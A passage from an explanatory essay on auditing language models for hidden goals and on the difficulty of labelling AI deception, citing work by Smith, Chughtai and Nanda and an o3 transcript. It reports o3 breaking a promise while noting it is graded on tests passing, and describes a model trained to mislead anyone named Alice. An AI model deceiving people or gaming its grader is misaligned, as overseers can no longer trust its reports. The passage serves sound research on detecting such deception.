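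The teams' success is good evidence that internal access helps, but we can't separate its effect from that of the documents, and an auditor of an ordinary model might not find documents as explicit. In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a replica of the model so that other researchers could test auditing methods on it.

### The dog at the back door

Audits of this kind assume that the training recipe establishes which goal the model has. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, question this assumption. Testing a lie detector for AI systems requires examples known to be deceptive and examples known to be honest. To label an answer as strategic deception, we have to know that the model believes something else and is trying to mislead somebody, and we usually have to infer both together from the same behaviour.

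They give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. To find out which, we could look at what it does when the owner is plainly sceptical. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may want Alice to believe something false, or it may only have a reflex that her name sets off. Its trainers know which answers they rewarded, but they can't tell from that which of the two they produced.

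Attributing beliefs to a model is as difficult as attributing goals. Researchers often use a prompt to pressure a model into contradicting something it stated elsewhere, and label the second statement a lie. Smith and colleagues show that a prompt can sometimes apparently change what the model believes, in which case the second statement may be honest. The model may also be treating the prompt as a request to play a part. They recommend varying the situation to see what the behaviour depends on, as Højmark and colleagues later did with o3. Smith and colleagues doubt that models trained as test cases avoid the problem, because researchers must also establish what those models believe and want.

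One of the late o3 transcripts seems to settle both questions. Before breaking its promise, the model writes that doing so is "explicit deception", and that its responses are usually graded on whether the tests pass. Smith and colleagues think such written reasoning is a sound basis for labels with current models, though perhaps not with later ones. Højmark and colleagues trust it less, because a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down, and what it writes often doesn't match what it then does.
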